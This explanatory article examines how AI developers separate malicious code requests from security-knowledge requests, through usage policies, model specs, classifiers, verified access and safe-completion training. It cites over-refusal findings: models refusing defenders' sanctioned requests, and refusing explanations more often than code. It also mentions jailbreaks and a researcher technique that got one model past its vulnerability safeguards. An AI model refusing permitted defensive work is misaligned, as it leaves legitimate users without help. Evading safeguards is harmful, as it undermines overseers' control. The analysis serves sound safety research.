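# Where AI assistants draw refusal lines between writing harmful code and explaining the knowledge behind it

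## Harmful code, security knowledge and the ways an assistant can refuse

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write software on request and explain how software works. Some of that software can do damage. One person may ask an assistant to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and another may ask how a keylogger works. The first is a code request, for software that would carry out a harmful act if run. The second is a knowledge request, for a plain-language explanation of a harmful technique or subject. Developers have to decide whether their assistants should answer both kinds of request, neither or only one.

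The usual reason for treating harmful code differently from the knowledge behind it is that a program runs as delivered. Someone who receives a working keylogger only has to get it onto the victim's machine, without needing to understand how it works, while someone who receives an explanation still has to write and debug the program. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) calls the code a ready-to-run weapon and the knowledge something that a human attacker must still apply.

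They complain that most tests of an assistant's caution don't account for this. Such tests measure a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Suppose a test contains fifty code requests and fifty knowledge requests. A model that declines all the code requests and answers all the knowledge requests scores 50%, the same as a model that writes all the malware and explains nothing, though few people would call the two equally safe.

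The second model is more plausible than it sounds. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) report that thirteen coding models tested on their own unpublished benchmark refused requests for knowledge more often than the matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If ready-to-run code is more dangerous than knowledge, those models refused the less dangerous requests more often.

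### Where the simple split breaks down

An explanation of harmful code can be anything from a sentence in an encyclopaedia to a design so complete that a competent programmer could type it up in an afternoon, and there is no natural stopping point in between. Anthropic's notes on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, list "high-level descriptions of cyber activity" among the uses it does not mean to block. The qualifier "high-level" limits that category to explanations without much detail.

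Plenty of code that looks harmful is harmless or even useful. A dozen-line program that records key presses only in its own window, and can't hide itself or send data anywhere, would make a reasonable classroom exercise. Defenders also need real attack code. A company that has installed a fix for a known flaw may want to run the attack against its own server to check whether the fix works. Tools and information that are useful to both attackers and defenders are called dual use, and Anthropic applies the term to every security capability.

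American courts have faced a similar difficulty with files for 3D-printing guns. A company and a gun-rights group challenged a New Jersey law on such files, arguing that it restricted speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that upheld the dismissal of their case. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that the court rejected the plaintiffs' sweeping argument and set out a five-factor test for when computer code counts as protected speech. Such a test would be unnecessary if all code were treated the same way.

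The distinction between harmful code and knowledge is most awkward for newly found vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker can use to break in. A report of one may be just a paragraph of English with no code. It may still be more valuable to an attacker than any keylogger, because unfixed flaws in important software are harder to find than keyloggers.

Anthropic's severity score depends on uplift, which is how much a model's answer adds to what a person could already do with other tools and sources. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell that month, when (by assumption) no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same trick with a present-day model would gain the attacker nothing, because every scanner now detects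 Log4Shell. The severity score would therefore drop to zero, even though the model did the same thing.

An explanation can give an attacker more uplift than code. A basic keylogger may add very little to what an attacker already has, while a paragraph about an unknown flaw may add a lot. For this reason, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, even though the output is information. But uplift is hard to measure because it depends on what every other tool can do at the time of the request, and this keeps changing. It is easier to see whether a request asks for a program or an explanation, so that distinction is still used as a rough substitute, though it sometimes leads to refusing code that adds little and allowing explanations that add a lot.

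Security professionals have their own reasons to resist limits on explanation. They have long held that finding flaws and publishing them responsibly does more good than harm, since a published report is more useful to the people who repair software than to those who attack it. US officials have described such disclosure as "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases, and Anthropic cites this position to support letting its models look for flaws. Young and Moody add that refusing to explain security topics would hurt teaching and research as well as defence. Security professionals defend access to capable models on similar grounds. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to reverse the decision. Their organiser, Alex Stamos,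 a former security chief of Facebook, complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

The case for disclosure only partly applies to assistants. A published report reaches people who can fix the flaw as well as people who would use it, whereas an assistant's answer reaches one person, who may tell nobody. Anthropic acknowledges that public reports can also help attackers, who sometimes work from the report or the fix to build an exploit (code that makes use of a vulnerability). It therefore blocks its assistant from writing exploits automatically but still allows much of the search for flaws.

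### Four places to enforce a line

A developer can enforce its refusal line through a usage policy, the model's trained behaviour, a safety classifier or a verified-access scheme, and users encounter these at different points.

A usage policy binds the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to create or distribute malware, or to create or install tools that monitor devices without the system owner's authorisation. It exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Writing a keylogger to try out on one's own laptop can therefore count as research, while putting the same program on a spouse's phone is a violation, even though the wording of the request might be identical. The policy's section on computer systems lists prohibited acts, and explaining how something works isn't one of them. Users see no sign of enforcement when they make a request. Any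 consequences come later, as a warning, a throttled account, a suspension or a ban.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and the model writes the refusal itself. The model may also give part of what the user wanted. OpenAI calls this a safe-completion, in which the model helps as much as the safety rules permit instead of fully complying or flatly refusing.

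A safety classifier is a separate AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It works separately from the model's training, so the model can refuse a request that the classifier allows, and the classifier can block one that the model would answer. Verified access, the last of the four, loosens the blocks for users whose identity and work the developer has checked.

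OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how these approaches apply to a single request. The user asks for a proof of concept (working demonstration code) for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With ordinary access to GPT-5.5, a classifier may flag the chat for possible cybersecurity risk and show a notice suggesting that the user rephrase or apply for verified access. Or the model may decline to write the exploit and offer a version scanner, detection rules or a document on fixing the flaw instead. A verified user gets the exploit, a vulnerable test server to run it on and written instructions.

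Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to a Fable model. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable Opus model answers by default, with a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers using the API receive only a response with a stop reason unless they have set up switching themselves. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI also rerouted flagged requests in its Codex coding tool in early 2026. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* was written, a test version of Codex displayed a notice of the switch, but other versions did not yet.

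A block of this kind restricts access to the stronger model's ability more than it restricts the subject. The Opus model has its own safeguards, but it may well answer the question that Fable's classifier blocked. This fits the reasoning about uplift, because an answer from a weaker model adds less to what an attacker already has.

Under verified access, what an assistant will help with depends on who is asking as well as on the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID, organisations for their registration details, and everyone for a description of their security work. It has had three tiers since October 2026, the highest for teams that test systems such as power grids. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, has two tiers and requires individual applicants to have a physical security key. Approved users face fewer interruptions, though neither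 company promises to eliminate them. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can err by complying with a harmful request or by declining a request that its developer's rules allow. The second error is called over-refusal, or false refusal. A test for one error doesn't measure the other. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests, so testers also need a set of harmless ones. *PurpCode* (2025), a project to train safer coding models, used 750 harmless requests for code that could be mistaken for malicious activity.

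Researchers also have to decide which answers count as refusals. When there are thousands of answers, they usually use a model judge, which is a language model that labels requests or grades answers. The PurpCode team replaced the test's original detector, which matched patterns in the text and was less accurate, with a model judge. Young and Moody used five model judges to sort requests into code and knowledge.

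Missing fewer malicious requests tends to mean blocking more harmless ones, and vice versa, because attackers and defenders can type the same words. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests, misses 10 and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. If the developer tightens the classifier until it misses only one malicious request, and wrong blocks rise to 3%, it stops nine more malicious requests and blocks another 19,980 harmless ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those nine requests could have done.

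Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the margin for that model as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless requests, so it unlocks little of value. Developers and outside experts look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

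That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that a fix to Fable 5's safeguards also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the technique had opened up only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the fix improved safety only slightly while blocking more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

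The trade-off between over-refusal and harm can change. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can reduce over-refusal without letting more harm through, and Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Verified access also helps because it establishes who is asking, which the wording of a request doesn't.

A filter that sorts requests by the wrong feature can also make both errors at once. The requests in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) all came from defenders in a sanctioned competition, and models refused 12.2% of them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that malicious requests get through when the person asking disguises their purpose. Making such a filter stricter or looser only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

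## The written rules: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Each company trains its models to follow its document and also has a usage policy for customers. Under both documents, whether a model should help depends mainly on how specific the answer would be and how much it would add to what the user already has, rather than on whether the user asks for code or knowledge.

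OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top, followed by the system, developer and user levels, and then by guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. The rules on dangerous information are root rules, which no customer can switch off. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for this chain of command over letting models judge for themselves what is good for society.

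The Spec describes intended behaviour, which users don't always get. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own specifications, also reports that significant gaps remain.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is harm minimisation, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in substance, with the same red lines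 and much the same chain of command. OpenAI had also revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to add guidance on teenage users. For those two revisions, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rules on dangerous information, though they record unspecified minor edits.

Some of the October 2026 changes still bear on cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now explains root rules less in terms of physical harm and more in terms of exposing private information or breaking the law. That fits malware better, since stealing a password causes no physical injury. Under a new note, models may not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so a model that may not write a piece of malware may not have another model write it either. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when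 the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule matters most for models that can run attack code as well as write it.

### Where an overview becomes a recipe

OpenAI's rule on information hazards forbids the model from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful acts. The model may still give neutral, factual information about dual-use subjects. The rule makes no exception for historical or informational purposes, so the model should give a historian of sabotage no more operational detail than anyone else.

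OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about how methamphetamine is made. The model may explain in general terms that illicit production involves combining certain chemicals, but it breaks the rule if it gives the process step by step. The two answers cover the same subject and differ only in how much usable detail they give. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post on the February 2025 version, similarly rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb but supports thoughtful answers to sensitive questions.

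Most questions about keyloggers are easy to sort this way. A model can explain that a keylogger intercepts key presses on their way to other programs and saves them, and that antivirus software looks for such programs. It would go too far if it listed, in order, each system function to call and explained how to keep the program hidden, even without including any code.

A working program is also a set of detailed steps, written for a computer instead of a person, so the rule should cover it too. The rule prohibits complete recipes and finished programs equally, although Young and Moody consider ready-to-run code more dangerous.

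The rule also fits software loosely because making methamphetamine at home is a crime almost everywhere, whereas recording key presses on one's own laptop is legal. It therefore doesn't settle whether someone who requests a keylogger without giving a purpose is asking for help with something illicit. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and comply. The model should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Read literally, this guidance favours writing a plain keylogger. A keylogger that hides from the machine's owner is harder to reconcile with good intentions, but the model has to infer this from the features requested.

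### Malicious code that the user pastes in

Under a separate rule that OpenAI calls the transformation exception, models should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content that the user has directly provided, even if they would normally refuse to produce the result. The rule covers, for example, a school IT technician who finds an unfamiliar script on a laptop, pastes it into ChatGPT and asks what it does. Permitted tasks include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version includes information hazards in the "restricted content" to which the exception applies.

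OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a user who already has a text gains little from a translated or reformatted copy, which many simpler tools could produce. People such as content moderators also have legitimate reasons to process dangerous material. The first argument fails once the model supplies something the user lacked, so OpenAI allows the model to output only material drawn from the user's input. The model may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions meant for a harmful act.

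The wording suits prose better than programs, so applying it to code takes some interpretation. Explaining what the technician's script does is the easy case, because that is an analysis of supplied text. It would probably satisfy the hazard rule even without the exception. Explaining why the script doesn't work is harder, because anyone who reads an accurate answer also learns how to fix the script.

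Turning a script's Russian comments into English plainly counts as translation. Rewriting the program in another programming language may also count if the new version does the same thing on the same machines. Adapting Windows malware to run on Macs shouldn't count, because the adapted program would need new parts and could reach victims that the original couldn't.

Code and prose differ most in the effect of small repairs. OpenAI lists grammar among the things a model may improve, and correcting the grammar of a threatening letter leaves the threat as it was. Adding a missing bracket to a program is an equally small edit, but it may be enough to make malware run. A user with a broken program doesn't yet have working malware, so the argument that the model adds little uplift no longer applies. The ban on supplying missing parts is also a reason to refuse. A model that follows the Spec should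 decline to debug ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), even if the bug is a typing error.

This is awkward for defenders, such as an analyst who wants to run a damaged sample on an isolated machine to see which servers it contacts. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception to its rules on restricted content, even for seemingly legitimate research, so the analyst's reason makes no difference. The model can still read the sample and list any addresses written in it, which may be enough.

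The exception also covers only content that the user includes directly, so an analyst would have to paste in a malware sample rather than link to it in a public collection. It applies only to information, so it lets a model with access to a computer explain the technician's script but not run it against somebody's server.

### Stated intent and the red line on cyber weapons

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should withhold help it would otherwise give when a user reveals an illicit purpose. The rule covers guidance, instructions, actionable steps and improvements to the user's own plans. In one example, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume. The model should refuse, even though the formula is taught in school geometry. It also breaks the rule if it declines to discuss bombs but still gives the volume of a sphere that size.

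OpenAI's reason for this refusal is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan, even though it would provide practically no uplift. By the same reasoning, the model should refuse to help someone who asks how keyloggers work because they want to read an ex-partner's messages, though it may mention the possible legal consequences. Anyone else who asked would get the explanation.

The transformation exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so illicit intent rules it out too. The assistant can translate a ransom note into German for a detective, but it can't translate the same note for a gang member who says the next victims are German. Under the Spec, then, the assistant should refuse an otherwise harmless request when the user reveals a bad purpose, and it should withhold hazardous content even when the purpose is good.

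OpenAI's firmest commitment on harmful software is a red line in the Spec's overview. Its models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms", which include the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. This rule also applies to both code and explanations, since either can help someone create a weapon. The passage doesn't define a cyber weapon, but its mention of weapons of mass destruction suggests something closer to software that shuts down a power grid than to a keylogger. Lesser malware presumably falls under the ordinary rules.

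### How Claude's constitution weighs a request

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that relies more on judgement and less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

Anthropic keeps a short list of hard constraints that Claude should never break, whatever its instructions are or however good an argument sounds. One forbids cyber operations that are clearly intended for a harmful offensive purpose and could cause substantial damage. Both conditions have to hold, so the constraint covers only flagrant cases, such as writing ransomware for someone who names a hospital as the target. It probably doesn't cover a keylogger for a single phone, because the damage is limited, or an exploit for someone who may well be a professional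 tester, because the purpose isn't clear.

In less flagrant cases Claude has to weigh costs and benefits. Anthropic's list of considerations includes how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect. It also includes how much Claude's help adds beyond what is freely available, and whether Claude would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information. OpenAI's hazard rule uses the same distinction between steps and general information, and its transformation exception is based on the same idea of added help. But OpenAI treats these as separate rules with largely fixed outcomes, whereas Anthropic treats them as considerations that others can outweigh. For example, a complete keylogger is as specific as an answer can be, but basic ones are easy to find, so Claude could reasonably decide that its version would make little difference.

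Anthropic also advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would work best across the whole group. Claude usually can't check who is asking, and many people send similar messages, so its answer works more like a policy than a single decision. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do very little.

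Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask Claude for a keylogger that hides itself: 850 are students doing an exercise, 50 are professional testers and 100 want to spy on a partner. If Claude writes the program for everyone, it equips 100 stalkers. If it refuses everyone, it turns away 900 people with good reasons. It could instead offer everyone a version that runs in a visible window, which would serve most of the students and be of little use to the stalkers. Only the testers would lose something they needed. The thought experiment will often favour a partial answer like this. Claude has to estimate the proportion of each group, but doesn't have to guess which group a particular sender belongs to. If there were 900 stalkers and 100 students, offering the visible version would seem much less worthwhile.

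The constitution also treats causing harm directly as worse than helping someone who then freely chooses to cause it. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to a student who later broke into one. By this measure, explaining malware and writing it are fairly close, since another person still has to decide to use the result. Carrying out an attack itself, as an agent, would be a bigger step for Claude. Young and Moody's ready-to-run program is more like a key to someone else's front door that a locksmith cuts for a customer, which is worse than teaching the class but less serious than breaking in.

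Stated reasons can count for or against a user. If a user announces an intention to steal, Claude should refuse help that it would normally give, much as under the Spec. A plausible professional reason can also make Claude more forthcoming, even if Claude can't verify it. The analyst with the damaged malware sample therefore has a better case for getting help under the constitution than under the Spec, but a liar can give the same reason. OpenAI relies more on verified access for professionals.

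### What the usage policies say about malicious code

The usage policies cover explanations in less detail because they govern what customers do. Besides malware and monitoring tools, Anthropic bans tools for denial-of-service attacks, automated tools for compromising many systems without authorisation, and remote-access tools built to operate below a system's normal security level. Several of these bans apply only to unauthorised work. The ban on creating malware isn't limited in this way, but the exemption for authorised research and tool development covers the whole section, so a researcher may still write malware for a lab machine.

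The policy's section on fraud is stricter about prose, at least if read literally. It bans generating content for phishing, social engineering or malware, and has no research exemption of its own. Companies often hire testers to send their staff fake phishing emails and see who clicks. The policy's research exemption clearly covers the attack code for such a test, but the text of the email is allowed only if an authorised test doesn't count as phishing.

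Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and the remaining safeguards adequate. It notes that triggering one of its real-time blocks doesn't by itself mean a user has violated the policy, so a programmer can follow the rules and still not get an answer.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, focus more on acts than on kinds of software. They forbid customers to destroy, compromise or breach someone else's system or property, including through malicious or abusive cyber activity. In a comment in the Model Spec, OpenAI says it doesn't write every such prohibition into the model's own rules because some violations depend on what people do with an answer afterward, which the model can't see. OpenAI deals with those violations mainly at the system level.

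### Cases the documents leave open

Both companies' documents should cover a complete malware design written in plain English, because it is specific enough to act on, even though a rule that restricted only code would miss it. For the same reason, a model that followed either document would refuse requests for working malware at least as often as requests for a general explanation of it. The thirteen coding models that Young and Moody tested refused knowledge requests more often than code requests. Unless the knowledge requests in their benchmark asked for unusually dangerous detail, those models weren't following a rule like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

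Newly found vulnerabilities are harder to classify. A paragraph identifying an unknown flaw in a web server contains no steps, so under the Spec it could count as neutral, factual information, even if it is very valuable to an attacker. The constitution handles this better because one of its considerations is how much Claude's help adds, which here is a lot. But most people who ask Claude to look for flaws in a program are probably checking their own work, which is a reason to answer. Anthropic assigns no weights to these competing considerations, and for Fable 5 it draws the line with a classifier instead.

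Neither document specifies how much detail is too much. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older methamphetamine example has the same weakness, because the acceptable answer contains almost no chemistry and the unacceptable one is a recipe, while many real questions fall somewhere between. For example, a student might ask why victims of one ransomware family recovered their files when victims of another didn't. The answer lies in specific mistakes in the first program, which are ordinary course material, but a criminal could also learn from them what to avoid.

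Under the Spec, the model has to decide whether such an answer amounts to actionable steps. Under the constitution, Claude has to estimate how much the answer adds to public sources. Unless Claude searches for them, its estimate won't account for attack tools and write-ups that have appeared in the months since its training ended.

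## Training a model to judge its answer: GPT-5's safe-completions and PurpCode

A rule against giving actionable steps has no effect until a developer trains a model to follow it. For years, developers usually trained models on a cruder rule, rewarding them for fully answering requests classed as acceptable and refusing the rest. In August 2025, OpenAI published a different method, safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. PurpCode, a University of Illinois project from the same year, trained a coding model to reason about written rules on cybersecurity. Both methods grade the answer a model writes, but they score partial help very differently.

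### Why a yes-or-no boundary fails

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two wordings of a request for the electrical specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking how to light the mixture. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered the engineering version with calculations and a parts list. It refused the other in one sentence, although a full answer to either would have contained the same information.

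According to Yuan and colleagues, refusal training teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe, so the model judges requests by whether they show bad intent. Dual-use requests often show no intent, and a model trained this way can only refuse them or answer in full. Developers can train it to refuse more often, in the extreme case refusing every question about virology, or they can accept that it will sometimes give dangerous detail.

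If someone asks how criminals steal passwords saved in a browser, a general answer could be useful to a parent, a bank employee or a software developer but would help a thief very little. A model rewarded only for full answers and refusals gets little training in writing answers like this.

OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour had the same flaw. The model refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled one that did. Yuan and colleagues think this suited early models such as the original GPT-4, but not later ones that can reason about a policy before they answer. Under the new policy, the model considers whether its response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. If a user asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves, for example, the model gives a broad overview of commonly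 known methods. The new policy is close to the Model Spec's distinction between neutral information and actionable steps.

Under the policy, facilitation can include step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting, so fixing broken malware would probably count. As under the Model Spec, the model should still decline if the user states a harmful aim, even when the information is general enough to give other users.

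### How safe-completion training works

The method extends deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI technique that taught o1 and o3 to reason about written safety policies before answering. It has two stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. The researchers take a prompt from a category such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, attach OpenAI's policy for that category, and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a model judge with access to the policy filters out unsafe examples. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it.

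Deliberative alignment told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives it a third option:

- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright.
- It refuses, with a brief reason and some constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

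The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two reward models, which are models trained to give scores, read the prompt and the final answer. One scores safety from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. The other scores helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and explaining a refusal well. The reward *r* is the product of helpfulness *h* and safety *s*:

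*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks how keyloggers stay hidden. With invented scores, four possible answers might compare like this:

| Possible answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions for hiding a keylogger | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General account of how keyloggers hide and how to detect them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
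| The same account with a few details slightly over the limit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores stops helpfulness from making up for a serious violation. Adding them instead would have given the complete instructions 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1. Multiplication also gives a bare refusal a low score, so training favors answers that are both safe and useful.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but an answer that slightly violates the policy can score higher than a fully compliant one if it is sufficiently more helpful. How often this happens depends on how sharply the safety score drops near the policy's limit.

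When a full answer is likely to lower its safety score, a model can still earn a good reward by helping indirectly. For example, in response to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give specifications and pointed the user to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems. It also offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers, which the user could fill in from the data sheets. This reply is safer than o3's parts list but less useful to a licensed fireworks technician. It is also mostly a refusal with good suggestions, so partly answering and refusing helpfully can differ little in practice.

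### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. The other two models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were deployed to users but differed in many other ways, including general ability, so only the controlled pair can show the effect of the training method by itself.

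The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers per prompt from each model. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, including cybercrime. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. Its labels were cautious, so some of the prompts labelled malicious were arguably dual-use. Yuan and colleagues give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of how subjective the sorting can be. A buffer overflow is a common memory flaw, and exploiting one is a standard exercise in security courses.

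A grader marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3, and safer on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

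The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more considerately, without giving the user any of what they asked for. A flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. On dual-use prompts, where people with good reasons for asking stand to gain most, the training method alone improved helpfulness only a little and safety more clearly.

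Within the illicit category, however, the controlled model with safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious prompts than the model with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, which fits a reward that tolerates small violations. The category also covers biological and chemical weapons and general wrongdoing, so the result doesn't show whether responses to malware requests got worse.

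Another grader, without access to the policy, rated how harmful each answer was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less often moderately or highly harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages exclude safe answers, so they don't measure how likely a user is to receive a dangerous answer.

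Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that these models fail "softer". A refusal-trained model that misjudges a request gives a complete answer, whereas a model that has learned to answer in general terms may include only one detail too many. This should work well for explanations, which become more dangerous gradually as they add detail. It may work less well for code, because a single harmful function can do damage as soon as someone runs the program, even if the rest is harmless.

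Human reviewers broadly agreed with the graders. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 Thinking had a similar advantage over o3. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained model, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

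The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a partly independent check on OpenAI's graders. OpenAI recruited them for their record on knowledge work, which didn't have to include security. A reviewer without a security background may not notice which line of an explanation would help an attacker.

### Whether later OpenAI models kept the method

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists safe-completions as a feature of every GPT-5 model and credits them with better handling of illicit requests. OpenAI was still using the approach a year later, at least as a standard for testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions and uses the safe completion rate as its main measure of how the model handles difficult prompts. OpenAI now also applies the idea to agents, grading a model's actions as well as its final reply.

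The term "safe completion" has become broader, though. OpenAI's safe completion rate counts any response that its policies don't disallow, including a flat refusal. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately and found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI still uses refusal training. Before Astra's release, it said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people who ask Astra the same security question can therefore get different amounts of detail, even though OpenAI designed safe-completion training to focus on the answer rather than the person asking.

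*ALTSTEER* (2026) also combines the two approaches. It steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, which improves the experience of users who are refused but doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

### PurpCode's rules for code and explanations

*PurpCode* started from Qwen2.5, an openly available family of models, and its main version has 32 billion parameters. The team wanted a model that would refuse to help with attacks and would also write code without security flaws. These aims are easy to confuse because both concern dangerous code. The first covers code that is dangerous by design, such as a keylogger, and the second covers accidental flaws in ordinary code, such as a login page that lets in people it should keep out.

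The rules ban code that could enable malicious activity, code with known security weaknesses, and explanations of how to conduct malicious activity. They allow harmless scripts, secure code, and explanations of general security knowledge and of code snippets, as long as the explanations leave out details that would help someone carry out an attack.

Code and explanations have separate rules but are treated much the same. A model judge checks each answer for malicious code and for malicious explanation, and finding either one counts as a violation. Working exploit code falls under the first category, and a step-by-step guide to exploiting a flaw falls under the second. A complete malware design in plain English, with no code, would also fail. Adding "for educational purposes only" does not change the verdict.

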